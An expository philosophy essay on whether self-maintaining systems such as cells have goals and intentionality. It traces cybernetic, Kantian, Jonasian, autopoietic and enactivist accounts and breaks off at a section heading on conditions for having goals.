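# Does a system that maintains its own boundary have goals and intentionality? Enactivist and predictive-processing accounts

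## What intentionality and purpose mean, and two older accounts of purpose

A living cell keeps itself distinct from the water around it. It builds a membrane, pumps ions across it and replaces molecules as they break down, and it dies when it can no longer do these things. Philosophers, biologists and neuroscientists disagree about whether this kind of activity gives a system goals, and whether it makes anything inside the system refer to anything outside it.

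Most of the current arguments come from two research programmes. Enactivists hold that mind grows out of the way organisms act in, and depend on, their surroundings. On their view, self-maintenance gives a cell a purpose, because a thing that can stop existing has something to lose. Defenders of the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed in the 2000s, describe self-maintenance as inference, in which the cell changes as if it were estimating the causes of what reaches its boundary. But Friston's mathematics also fits steam-engine governors and pendulums, and few people would say that a pendulum estimates anything.

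The dispute is older than enactivism and predictive processing. In the 1940s the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, explained purpose in terms of feedback and argued that a torpedo can have a purpose. A rival tradition, from Immanuel Kant to the twentieth-century philosopher Hans Jonas, ties purpose to the way a living thing makes and remakes itself. Many of today's positions descend from one of these two accounts.

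### Aboutness, content and goals

Intentionality is the property of being directed at or about something. Franz Brentano brought the medieval term back into use in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), where he proposed it as the feature that separates mental phenomena from physical ones. Fear, for example, is fear of something, and a judgment is a judgment that something is so. Unlike the object of a kick, the object of a mental state need not exist, so a child can be afraid of a ghost. Intentionality covers more than intending to act. A memory of milk and a doubt about whether there is any left both have it, as does an intention to buy milk.

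The content of a state is how it represents the world as being, so a state with content has correctness conditions. The belief that there is milk in the fridge is correct if there is milk in the fridge and incorrect if there is none. Content is hard to explain in purely physical terms because it allows for error. Tree rings correlate with years and smoke correlates with fire, but these correlations are not themselves correct or incorrect. If someone counts the rings and gets the tree's age wrong, the error is in that person's judgment.

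Philosophers also distinguish original from derived intentionality. The marks on a road map are about roads only because people made and use them that way, so their intentionality is derived. A traveller's belief about the road has original intentionality if it is about the road without depending on an interpreter. Most philosophers think derived intentionality must ultimately depend on something with original intentionality, and much of the interest in cells comes from the hope that cells have it.

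The philosopher Christian Wolff coined "teleology" in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends of things, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). A function is what a part is for, as a heart is for pumping blood. A goal is an outcome towards which a whole system directs its behaviour, so a heart can have a function without having a goal. Both functions and goals involve a norm, a standard by which a process can go well or badly. A fluttering heart is failing at something, whereas a stone rolling into a ditch is not. A norm can come from outside the thing it applies to, as when wine drinkers set the standard for a good corkscrew. The dispute is over whether any system supplies its own norms.

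One answer bases biological norms on evolutionary history. The biologist Francisco Ayala argued in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (1970) that natural selection, though mechanistic, accounts for end-directed structures in organisms, and that biology cannot do without teleological explanation. Selection explains how eyes came to be for seeing. Enactivists claim that an organism's present activity, apart from its ancestry, also gives it goals, and selection leaves that question open.

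Daniel Dennett thought it was a mistake to search for a system's "own" goals. In work begun in 1971 and collected in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. One can work through its physics or rely on what its designers built it to do. One can also take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the position, then asking which move a sensible player would choose. Dennett claimed that if this strategy reliably predicts a wide range of a system's behaviour, the system has beliefs and goals in the only sense there is. He applied the idea to thermostats as well as people. He also denied that human aboutness is original in any deep sense, since evolution shaped us roughly as designers shaped the computer.

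This is a stronger position than as-if attribution, on which one talks of beliefs and goals because doing so predicts behaviour well, but leaves open, or denies, that the system has any. Dennett held that there is no further question about whether the system has them. One objection is that this gives goals to too many things. One could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that it can do so by keeping still. Dennett answered that this attribution adds no predictive power, because anyone could already predict that the lectern would stay put. Another objection is that usefulness depends on the user, and a being who could calculate the path of every particle would never need to mention goals. Dennett replied that such a being would still miss a real pattern in the behaviour, one that holds across countless differences in physical detail. If he is right, a cell and a thermostat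 have goals for the same kind of reason, and self-maintenance matters only as one more source of predictable behaviour. Later researchers have turned the stance into formal tests.

### What self-maintenance might be enough for, or needed for

Three claims about self-maintenance often travel together in this literature, and they can come apart.

One claim is that self-maintenance suffices for having goals. Anyone who accepts this but denies that a candle flame has goals must explain why the flame does not really maintain itself. A second claim is that self-maintenance suffices for aboutness, and here the bacterium is the harder case. Things can plausibly go well or badly for a bacterium, but it takes a further argument to show that any of its internal states has content that could be correct or incorrect. The third claim is that self-maintenance is necessary, so that nothing without it could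 have goals or aboutness of its own. A homing torpedo looks like a counterexample, since it destroys itself in reaching its goal, if it has one.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. For example, proving that bacteria have goals would not show that only self-maintaining things have them.

### Why a cell has to work to stay a cell

If a hundred molecules move freely in a box, the chance of finding all of them in the left half at a given moment is 1 in $2^{100}$, or about 1 in $10^{30}$. The molecules spread out because there are far more ways of being spread out than of being bunched up, not because a force pushes them apart. Random thermal motion carries them from rare arrangements into common ones. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a given large-scale description, and the second law of thermodynamics describes this drift towards the common ones.

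A bacterium is a very rare arrangement of molecules. It holds many substances at concentrations well above those outside, and its membrane leaks. Moving one mole of an uncharged substance up a tenfold difference in concentration takes at least 5.7 kilojoules of work at 25 °C, and the cell has to keep doing this work because the substance leaks back. It also has to rebuild its proteins as they unfold and its membrane as it suffers damage. The energy for all this comes from food. The cell is an open system, one that exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, and it stays ordered by giving off heat and waste, which raises the entropy outside by more than the entropy inside falls. When the food runs out, the concentration differences even out and the cell's contents mix with the surrounding water.

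Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, saw a likeness between organisms and machines. In a 1950 passage quoted in *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*, he described the machine, like the organism, as a device that seems to resist the general increase of entropy locally and for a time. The likeness is real, but a thermostat does not have to resist anything to remain a thermostat. Its metal and plastic are stable without any upkeep, and after a year in a drawer it will still switch a heater. Order requires continual work only if it would run down when left alone.

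A candle flame, like a cell, maintains itself. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and the rising hot gas draws in fresh air, so the flame keeps its shape while its matter constantly changes. But a flame does nothing to find more wax. *Escherichia coli*, the common gut bacterium, swims in straight runs broken by random tumbles. It tumbles less often when the concentration of certain nutrients has been rising over the last few seconds, so it drifts towards food. These three examples recur in the arguments. The thermostat regulates something without maintaining itself, the flame maintains itself without regulating much, and the bacterium does both.

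### Purpose as negative feedback

The cybernetic account of purpose came out of the Second World War. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. The account also drew on physiology through Arturo Rosenblueth, who had been the chief collaborator of Walter Cannon. Cannon gave the name homeostasis to the body's way of holding quantities such as its temperature steady.

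Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, define purpose by considering only what goes into an object, what comes out, and how the two are related. They define behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is active when the object itself supplies the energy, which excludes the motion of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful when it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event.

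In their examples, a clock serves its designer's purpose, but its own behaviour is not purposeful because its movement does not tend towards any final condition. They called a target-seeking torpedo intrinsically purposeful, but not a gun, which can be aimed but can equally well be fired at random. In the cases that interested them most, the difference is negative feedback, meaning that the margin of error between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next. They reserved the word "teleological" for this behaviour. A snake's strike at a frog does not qualify, because it is over before any feedback from the frog could alter it. An amoeba following a moving source does qualify, and so does a cat chasing a mouse. The cat heads for where the mouse will be, but there is no evidence that the amoeba extrapolates.

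A thermostat shows the mechanism in numbers. Suppose a room loses 0.2 kilowatts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the street. The dial stands at 20 °C, and the heater delivers 1 kilowatt for every degree by which its sensor reads below the dial. If the street is at 5 °C, the room temperature $T$ settles where heating equals loss:

$$1 \times (20 - T) = 0.2 \times (T - 5)$$

This gives 17.5 °C, with the heater running at 2.5 kilowatts. If the street then cools by six degrees, to −1 °C, the room cools, the error grows, and the heater delivers more power until the room settles at 16.5 °C with the heater at 3.5 kilowatts. The room has lost one degree. With the heater fixed at 2.5 kilowatts, it would have lost all six and settled at 11.5 °C. The loop cancels five sixths of the disturbance, even though nothing in it measures the street temperature.

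A stronger response to error would hold the room closer to 20 °C, but strong corrections that arrive late overshoot. Rosenblueth and colleagues described how a light-seeking machine with badly damped feedback swings past its target, corrects too hard, and swings further the other way. They compared this to what happens when patients with disease of the cerebellum lift a glass of water: the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. From this analogy they conjectured that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. They had no experiment to support the conjecture, but it showed that reasoning about purpose could lead to a hypothesis about a particular organ.

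They also concluded that the same behavioural analysis applies to organisms and machines, which differ greatly in structure but had "so far" shown no qualitative difference that would call for separate methods. Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) brought the programme to a much larger public.

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby added the idea closest to the later concept of viability. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he defined an organism's essential variables as the quantities, such as body temperature and blood sugar, that must stay within limits for the organism to survive. He called behaviour adaptive when it keeps them within those limits. He also described how a machine could find such behaviour without foresight, by putting one feedback loop on top of another.

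Suppose the room above holds seedlings that die below 15 °C, and the street falls to −13 °C. The room settles at 14.5 °C, which is too cold for them. A second loop, which acts only when the temperature crosses the 15 °C limit, then changes the heater's response at random. If it picks 0.5 kilowatts per degree, the room starts cooling towards 10.6 °C, and the loop picks again. If it picks 2 kilowatts per degree, the room settles at 17 °C and the changes stop. Ashby built a machine called the homeostat on this principle. It had four interacting units that switched to new settings whenever a needle moved too far.

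Ashby's account gives the system a goal that is not just wherever it ends up. An organism ceases to exist outside its limits, so those limits are not a matter of taste. The heater's limits are, because at 14.5 °C the seedlings die but the heater is unharmed.

### Whose goal is it?

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) called the 1943 essay highly original but criticised it thoroughly. He objected to some of its definitions as too loose. If behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, for example, a perfectly static object exhibits behaviour so long as other things move around it. His deeper objection was to the phrase "may be interpreted", which leaves open who does the interpreting. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes, because almost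 any state that a process brings about can pass for its goal.

The thermostat supports his view better than one might expect. Its final temperature was 17.5 °C, or 16.5 °C when the street was colder, but its error is measured from 20 °C. It also reliably causes gas to burn. Everyone says the goal is 20 °C, but everyone already knows what thermostats are for. An outsider could discover by experiment that the heater shuts off at 20 °C, which would make that temperature special but not yet a goal.

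Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, replied with some exasperation that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper. Their best-known example, which *The Things We Do* quotes, is a car chasing a man. They saw no important difference, for the analysis of what the car is doing, between a car with a driver and one with sensors and an automatic steering mechanism. They argued that purpose is useful to science only if an observer can recognise it from the act, without speculating about the nature of the thing that acts.

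In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* printed the critique, the reply and a rejoinder by Taylor in a single issue. Taylor granted that the reply had removed some difficulties, but he still held that purposes involve beliefs and desires, in a broad sense of both words. He also observed that the cybernetic thesis was hardly new. Perry had examined nearly the same idea in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Perry's own account tied purpose to action that agrees with the agent's expectation. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* judges many of Taylor's objections to the 1943 examples justified in retrospect, but argues that he misunderstood negative feedback.

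The car example supports the cybernetic side more than it may seem to, because we can test whether the car turns when the man dodges. A controlled process compensates when someone interferes with it, unlike one that merely happens to end somewhere. The control theorist William Powers later argued that a natural control system is organised around its own inputs, and that the effects that interest an observer may be by-products. Suppose a lamp beside the thermostat makes the sensor read three degrees too warm. With the street back at 5 °C and the heater at its original setting, the room drops to 15 °C while the sensor reads 18 °C. The thermostat was regulating the temperature of its sensor all along, and it was the householder who wanted a warm room. So there is a fact about which variable a loop controls, and Taylor's objection fails to that extent.

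It does not fail altogether. Someone set the dial to 20 °C, and examining the loop will not reveal why 20 is better than 12 for the thermostat. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pressed another difficulty in 1959. A cat may crouch at a mousehole when there is no mouse. By the 1943 definition, which requires a relation to another object, the cat then has no goal. This is Brentano's problem again. Intentionality was puzzling because it involves being directed at something that may not exist, and a signal from the goal cannot account for that directedness when there is no goal to send one.

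### Kant's tree and Jonas's metabolism

Kant had approached purpose differently, by asking how the parts of a thing come to be there. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) he called an organism a natural purpose, meaning a thing that is both cause and effect of itself. His example is a tree. It produces other trees of its kind, it grows by turning foreign matter into its own, and its parts sustain one another. The trunk feeds the leaves, and a tree that repeatedly loses its leaves will die. In a watch, one wheel moves another but does not produce it. A watch does not replace a missing part or repair itself, and its organisation comes from the watchmaker. By this standard the homing torpedo, like the watch, is not a natural purpose.

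Kant held that the idea of a natural purpose guides our investigation of living things and that we cannot make sense of them without it, but that it does not entitle us to assert that purposes are really at work in nature. The tree does produce itself, but its purpose is part of how beings like us have to judge it. Kant therefore did not claim to show that organisms, unlike machines, have purposes, and his view is closer to as-if attribution than the views of many of his later admirers.

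Jonas took the step that Kant refused. *Life at the Margins of Matter* (2026) describes a central aim of his philosophical biology as restoring the distinction between organic and inorganic matter, which he thought modern Western philosophy had lost. He had already expressed the idea in his wartime letters to his wife, the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, where he wrote that the essence of life is not the matter that makes up a living thing at any moment but an organising form "which has itself for a goal". Unlike a stone, which remains the same stone because it keeps the same matter, an organism stays the same by constantly changing its matter, and it cannot stop. Jonas called this a needful freedom, because the organism is independent of any particular piece of matter but wholly dependent on a continuing supply.

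Jonas turned the idea against cybernetics in a 1953 essay, reprinted in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He distinguished serving a purpose from having one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launched it. It has something like a sense organ and something like a limb, with a loop between them, but it has nothing like the hunger that connects an animal's eyes to its legs. He also rejected the comparison between food and fuel, because an animal's food becomes the animal, while an engine remains the same engine as it burns fuel. Warren McCulloch, an early cyberneticist, had written in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* that considerations of energy "were immaterial" and that what went around the circuit was information. Jonas thought that leaving out energy and matter also left out the reason anything could be important to the creature.

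Jonas's argument is roughly that an organism exists only through continual exchange with its surroundings, which its own activity keeps going. Whether the organism continues to exist therefore depends on whether that activity succeeds, and so the outcome matters to the organism. The steps before this conclusion are biology, but the claim that the outcome matters to the organism is contested. A candle flame also exists only through exchange, which its own burning keeps going, and it goes out when the burning fails. If nothing matters to the flame, then either Jonas needs a premise about what organisms have and flames lack, or dependence on one's own activity does not amount to having a stake.

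Jonas thought we can tell that an organism has something at stake because we know from our own bodies what need is like. Only a living being can recognise life, he argued, and a purely mathematical intelligence looking at an amoeba would see only chemistry. This raises Taylor's question again, since an observer is still supplying the purpose, this time from sympathy with another living body. Also, not everything organisms do serves their own continuation. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies, yet its spawning seems as purposeful as anything else it does.

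Still, Jonas had identified a difference that the feedback account leaves out. A thermostat regulates just as well after its dial is turned from 20 to 12 degrees, but what counts as failure for a bacterium cannot be reset in this way. Neither Jonas nor Kant described the organisation of processes behind this difference precisely enough for a biologist to check whether a given system has it. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela tried to do so in the 1970s with the concept of autopoiesis, in which a network of processes produces its own components and boundary.

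## Self-producing systems and the first theory of biological meaning, 1972 to 2002

In the 1960s the neurobiologist Maturana taught biology to medical students in Santiago de Chile, who kept asking him what had appeared on Earth when life began and had stayed the same in living things ever since. He could list features such as growth, reproduction and irritability, but to know when the list was complete he would already have had to know what a living system was. In *A Factory that Makes Itself*, the cognitive scientist Randall Beer calls such a list the "characteristics answer" to the question of what life is, and contrasts it with the "components answer", which lists the materials that living things contain. Maturana and his former student Varela instead looked for a form of organisation that all living things share whatever their materials, and they named it autopoiesis, from the Greek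 for self-production.

### What a cell does and a crystal does not

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), the English edition of work first published in Spanish in 1972, Maturana and Varela distinguish a system's organisation from its structure. The organisation consists of the relations that make the system the kind of thing it is. The structure consists of its actual components and the relations among them. Replacing a bicycle's steel frame with an aluminium one changes its structure but not its organisation, while taking the bicycle apart destroys its organisation. A cell constantly replaces its molecules, so its structure keeps changing, but its organisation stays the same as long as it lives.

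An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components which regenerate the network through their interactions (self-production) and make the system a distinct unit in the space where they exist (self-distinction).

A cell meets both conditions. Its DNA specifies proteins, which carry out the reactions that make more nucleic acids, proteins and lipids. Small molecules from the same reactions speed up some processes and slow down others. Lipids and proteins form the membrane, which keeps the molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue.

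A salt crystal is not a self-producing system. It grows in drying brine, and a chipped corner may even fill in again, but its organisation is only an arrangement of ions in space, and no ion makes another ion. If every process in the crystal stopped, the crystal would still be there, whereas a cell whose processes stopped would begin to break down. A car does depend on many processes, but it is not self-producing either, because none of them makes its parts, such as pistons.

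Self-distinction excludes some harder cases. Maturana and Varela point out that an autocatalytic reaction does not set its own limits. Its molecules speed up the production of more molecules like themselves, which looks like self-production, but the flask keeps them together. The candle flame seems to fail in the same way. It keeps itself going, but its edge is just where the burning stops, and it produces nothing that contains it.

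Maturana and Varela claimed that autopoiesis in physical space is necessary and sufficient for life. They also held that it does not come in degrees, and that any "intermediate" system exists only in the description of someone comparing autopoietic systems with other systems.

In their terms, an autopoietic system such as a cell is a homeostat that holds its own organisation constant, much as a thermostat holds a temperature roughly constant. This definition is more specific than anything in Jonas, because a biologist can ask whether each component of a system is made by some process within it.

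### Machines without purposes

Maturana and Varela, who introduced the idea of autopoiesis, called living systems machines, meaning systems whose operation follows from the relations among their parts. At first they denied that any machine has a purpose as part of its organisation. A car's use, for example, belongs to the people who drive it, and an engineer can describe everything the car does without mentioning where anyone wants to go. Many later readers nevertheless took autopoiesis as a theory of where purposes come from.

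Maturana and Varela treated organisms in the same way. Each state of a cell follows from the state before it and from whatever disturbs it. An observer who has watched many cells can consider an early state and a late one together, and so can say that the cell takes up sugar in order to grow. They regarded this statement as a handy abbreviation that helps a listener know what to expect but does not refer to anything at work in the cell. They concluded that living systems are "purposeless systems". Maturana's own reason was that words like "purpose" and "function" always characterise a thing by its relation to something else, and he wanted to describe an autonomous system in terms of itself.

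On this view, observers only describe organisms as if they had goals. This raises a difficulty, because the observers are organisms too. Maturana and Varela came close to saying so when they mentioned organisms that "may even appear capable" of setting a purpose in advance and gave themselves as the example. If no living system has purposes, it is hard to see what people contribute when they give a machine an aim.

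Yet they did not deny that organisms know things. Maturana had written in 1970 that living is a process of cognition, with or without a nervous system. The philosopher Evan Thompson (2004) explains in *Life and mind* that Maturana meant effective conduct, not the representation of an independent world. In that sense, a bacterium that keeps itself going in its surroundings knows something. The original theory therefore treated all organisms as cognitive but denied that they have purposes, and Varela spent the next three decades working on that combination.

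### A cell in a computer

Maturana and Varela built a computer model with their colleague Ricardo Uribe to show that a self-producing unit could arise from simple local rules. *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) presented the model as a minimal case that satisfies the definition of autopoiesis.

The model is a flat grid on which particles move at random. Most of them are substrate, the raw material, and among these there is a catalyst. The particles change in three ways:

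- Production: two substrate particles near the catalyst turn into a single link. The catalyst itself does not change.
- Bonding: links that meet can join up. Each link bonds with at most two others, so they form chains, and a chain can close into a ring.
- Decay: any link may break down at random into two substrate particles.

Chains also act as a selective barrier. In *Patterns of Life*, Varela (1997) says that substrate passes through them easily, free links hardly at all, and the catalyst never.

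Suppose a chain closes around a catalyst. Substrate keeps drifting in through the ring, and the catalyst turns it into links that cannot easily get out, so loose links build up inside. If the ring has twelve links and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of decaying at any step, a gap will open about every 84 steps on average. The catalyst could then escape, and the ring would crumble without new links. But usually one of the many loose links nearby drifts into the gap and bonds with both ends before the catalyst gets out. The ring thus holds in the catalyst that makes the links needed to repair it.

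The chemist Pier Luigi Luisi and his colleagues later made something similar in the laboratory. Varela reports that they produced reverse micelles, tiny water droplets in an oily medium, each coated with soap-like molecules. A reaction inside the droplet produced more of these molecules.

The computer model does not meet the definition in one respect, because nothing in the model produces the catalyst, which takes part in every act of production. In a cell, the network produces its own enzymes.

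The engineer Barry McMullin found a more embarrassing problem when he set out to program the model again. In *Computational Autopoiesis*, McMullin (1997) compared the published algorithm with the results printed alongside it and found significant discrepancies. Unpublished FORTRAN IV code for an early version had survived, and it contained an interaction that none of the descriptions mentioned. McMullin and Varela then wrote a new version of the model and reported that this interaction, "chain-based bond inhibition", was critical to the result. It keeps loose links near an intact stretch of chain from bonding with one another. Without it, the links that crowd inside the ring bond together and stop moving, so few loose ones are left to reach a gap.

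For 23 years, anyone who followed the published rules would have had trouble reproducing the published result. The definition of autopoiesis does not depend on that result, and the ring does repair itself once the missing rule is included. But the model is weaker evidence than it seemed that self-repair arises easily. In 1997 Varela still wrote that the unit and its self-repair come from very simple rules, and he attributed the repair to the rates of diffusion and decay. The repair also required a rule whose effect is to keep spare parts in reserve.

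### Is a glider autopoietic?

Beer examined in detail what the definition implies for a simpler system, the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that goes through four shapes in four steps and returns to its original shape one square further along a diagonal.

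In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), Beer counts the dead cells that touch a live one as part of the glider. They are its boundary, because the pattern keeps its shape only if they are dead. The glider therefore has 22 cells, five live and 17 dead. In *Characterizing Autopoiesis in the Game of Life* (2015), he treats each application of the rules as a process that takes the current states of a cell and its eight neighbours and produces that cell's next state. The next round of processes works on these products, which include the dead cells of the new boundary. On this account, the glider is a closed network of processes that produces its own components and boundary.

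Beer could then define Maturana's "cognition" precisely for the glider. Another 24 cells border the glider, each live or dead, so it can meet $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, different immediate surroundings. Some of these destroy it. Its cognitive domain is the set of encounters it can undergo while remaining a glider, together with the change each one causes in it.

A few cases are easy to check by hand. Take a glider whose bottom row has three live cells and which is travelling down and to the right. A lone live cell two squares above its topmost cell dies at the next step and makes no difference. Two squares to the right of the glider's middle row, the same lone cell brings two extra cells to life and the glider is gone. A particular arrangement of four live cells (marked o) does something stranger:

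```
now            next step
o . # . . o    . . . . . .
. . . # . .    . . . # . .
. # # # . o    . . # # . .
. . . . . o    . . # . # .
```

All four die, and what remains is a glider travelling back the way it came.

An observer might say that the glider met an obstacle and turned round, but it would be odd to say that it made or avoided a mistake. The glider has a cognitive domain in Maturana's sense, yet nothing in that domain has content that could be correct or incorrect. This is evidence that cognition in his sense is not enough for aboutness.

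It is less clear that the glider is autopoietic. In its favour, its network is closed, it marks itself off from the rest of the grid, and it can cease to exist. Against it, the rules produce a state for every cell of the grid at every step, including the empty parts, so the requirement of production is very easy to meet. By the same criteria, the block also seems to qualify. A block is a square of four live cells that never changes because each has the other three as neighbours, and it looks much more like a crystal than like a living cell. A glider alone on an empty grid will also travel for ever without needing food or wearing out.

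Maturana and Varela cannot easily use that last point to exclude the glider, because they deliberately left energy out of the definition. They assumed that if the components exist, the energy to run them is already supplied. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, argue that autopoietic theory is mostly compatible with an account of thermodynamics and of the inherent instability of living things. That seems right, but a theory can be compatible with instability without requiring it. Maturana and Varela could still say that a glider is not alive, since they equated life only with autopoiesis in physical space.

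Thompson mentions an argument that would exclude every pattern of this kind. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen held that in an organism every process that makes something is itself produced by another process inside the organism, and that no computer can simulate a system closed in this way. Letelier and colleagues argued in 2003 that autopoietic systems are a special case of Rosen's systems. If both claims are right, neither the 1974 model nor a glider is autopoietic. But the claim about computers is doubtful, because Mossio, Longo and Stewart published a computable version of Rosen's closure in 2009.

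Beer used the glider as a toy model to make definitions exact. If a glider is autopoietic, anyone who derives purposes from autopoiesis alone must also attribute purposes to it.

### Sugar, food and what is missing

In the 1990s Varela began to argue that self-production gives rise to meaning. His main example, which goes back to a 1991 essay and appears again in the 1997 paper, is a bacterium swimming up a sucrose gradient. A chemist can describe the sucrose molecules, the membrane and the beating flagella without mentioning food. Sucrose becomes food only where there is a bacterium whose metabolism uses it to keep going.

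Varela therefore distinguished an organism's environment, which is what a physicist or chemist finds around it, from its world, which is those surroundings as they bear on the organism's continuation. He called the difference a "surplus of signification". He later preferred to say that living is sense-making, and enactivists still use the term for how an organism treats its surroundings as good or bad for itself.

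In Varela's account, the surplus of meaning comes from breakdowns. A metabolite runs low or the membrane tears, and the organism acts to correct what is missing. His simplest example was the ring in the 1974 model, where a gap triggers its own repair. Nothing outside the organism determines in advance which molecules matter, so the organism has to determine this itself.

The claim about food is correct. The common laboratory strain K-12 of *E. coli* cannot live on sucrose, so the same molecule can be food for one bacterium and not for another. But this shows only that being food is a relation between a molecule and a metabolism. Petrol is fuel for a car and not for a bicycle, and few people would conclude that petrol means something to the car. Jonas's distinction between food and fuel is real, but it concerns what the sugar does, and we need a further argument to show that this gives the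 sugar a meaning for the bacterium.

Varela wrote that the link between an organism and its world is the very essence of intentionality, as both phenomenologists and cognitive scientists use the word, and he proposed a hypothesis about how it arises in nature. If this is right, self-production would be enough to give a system intentionality. But he described how things can be relevant to an organism without explaining how any state of a bacterium could be wrong about sugar.

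Even then he resisted attributing purpose to organisms. He wrote that an organism acts on what is missing "so that" its identity might continue, but immediately added that the phrase implied no teleology and described only what follows from the circular logic of autopoiesis.

### Varela changes his mind

Thompson, who had written *The Embodied Mind* (1991) with Varela and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, thought this position was untenable. In June 1999 he wrote to Varela that it fit poorly with his growing commitment to phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it. Both men had been reading Kant and Jonas. Varela replied that he was "still quite suspicious" of teleology and preferred to talk of original intentionality and sense-making rather than an "elusive principle of purpose". Thompson did not think this helped, because making sense of something as good or bad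 for oneself already sounds purposive. By the time he raised the point again in December, Varela had changed his mind and thought that one does recover "a full fledged teleology", and that it is intrinsic to life in action.

*Life after Kant* (2002), by Andreas Weber and Varela, made the new view public after Varela's death. They distinguish two things that biologists call teleology. One is the apparent design of organisms, which Darwin explained by natural selection. The other is intrinsic teleology, the purposes an organism has in its own activity, and they complain that biologists allow these only as a manner of speaking. They propose to accept that organisms are "subjects having purposes", reversing the usual practice of making purposes respectable by translating talk of goals into talk of causes. They think autopoiesis lets them claim as fact that organisms have purposes, which Kant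 had allowed only as a way of judging organisms.

Thompson sets out the route from self-production to meaning as a chain of claims. With Weber and Varela's conclusion added, it goes roughly as follows:

1. A living thing is an autopoietic system.
2. By producing itself and its boundary, it makes itself an individual, whether or not anyone is there to pick it out.
3. It has to keep producing itself in order to exist, and some of what it meets helps it to continue while other things threaten it.
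4. It therefore has a perspective of its own, from which its surroundings are good or bad.
5. So it has a concern for its own continuation, and what it does to continue has a real purpose.

The first three claims belong to biology and, apart from the glider, contain little to dispute. The step from self-production to concern comes between the third claim and the fourth. Saying that sugar helps a bacterium to continue is different from saying that continuing is good from the bacterium's point of view. Air also helps a candle flame to continue, which is the difficulty Jonas already faced.

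Weber and Varela support this step with Jonas's appeal to our own experience rather than with cell biology. In a passage that Thompson quotes, they write that people know teleology from their own wish to go on existing, and so can understand a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical.

Where a concept comes from does not settle what it applies to, even if people do get the concept of purpose that way. A child who has only been pushed by people may well think the wind wants something. Thompson defends the argument but also weakens it by doubting that single cells are conscious. He thinks their selfhood probably involves no awareness and no access to their own sense-making. If he is right, a bacterium lacks the wish to go on existing that was supposed to acquaint us with purpose. It shares only a pattern of activity with us, and Maturana and Varela had already described that pattern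 without appealing to purposes.

No one can reset a bacterium's limits as one resets a thermostat, so the argument gives a non-arbitrary account of what the bacterium's goal would be if it had one, but does not yet show that it has one. Autopoiesis alone also provides little basis for distinguishing better from worse, because on the original account a system either is autopoietic or is not. Ezequiel Di Paolo later added the condition of adaptivity for that reason.

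Thompson also tried to reconcile Varela's early and late views. He suggested that purpose is absent from the autopoietic organisation, as the 1972 text says, and emerges only when a concrete organism interacts with its surroundings. This removes the contradiction, but Maturana and Varela had anticipated the argument. They had assigned any relation between an organism's changes and the events that disturb it to the domain of the observer, so they would have regarded a purpose that emerges in the interaction as something the observer adds.

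### The protest of Villalobos and Ward

In 2015 the philosophers Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward defended the original theory against the enactivists. They noted that enactivists and followers of Maturana agree on how an organism and its surroundings affect each other. Both describe a loop in which a bacterium's movements change what it senses, which in turn changes how it moves. Enactivists conclude that this loop gives the bacterium a point of view and a world that means something to it, but Villalobos and Ward deny that this follows.

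Part of their case is against the enactivist claim that an organism determines itself, while an outside agent controls a cash machine. In Maturana's theory, every physical system determines what happens to it. A blow only triggers a change, and whether the object dents, rings or shatters depends on its make-up. This is as true of stones and cash machines as of bacteria, so self-determination cannot be what makes bacteria special. Closure, the circular arrangement of a system's processes, is a separate matter in Maturana's theory and implies no norms.

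They make a similar point about selectivity. A bacterium responds to only some features of its surroundings because of how its parts fit together, and enactivists treat this as the beginning of a meaningful world. But iron also responds to damp air and not to dry nitrogen, and nobody thinks that damp air matters to iron. Villalobos and Ward trace the enactivist conclusion to Jonas's attitude that we may attribute to other organisms what we find in our own lives. In a second paper, published in 2016, they called this attitude anthropomorphic and warned that it would put enactivism at odds with cognitive science. Maturana instead sees living things as natural phenomena like rivers and lightning, which nobody explains by what they want.

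This reading of the 1972 theory is right. Maturana and Varela built the theory from relations of production among components and deliberately excluded purposes, so no one can derive purposes from it without adding a premise. But a theory can omit purposes without showing that organisms lack them, and if structural determination rules out purposes in bacteria, it also rules them out in people. Villalobos and Ward say that the original theory may be misguided and that enactivists may find other grounds for their view.

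Such grounds would have to start from the difference between the bacterium and the iron. Iron reacts with damp air and turns into rust, whereas a bacterium takes up sugar and so remains a bacterium. Its selectivity helps keep it in existence. The same is true of a flame, however, which a theory of biological purpose still has to exclude.

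## Conditions for having goals of one's own, 2005 to 2017

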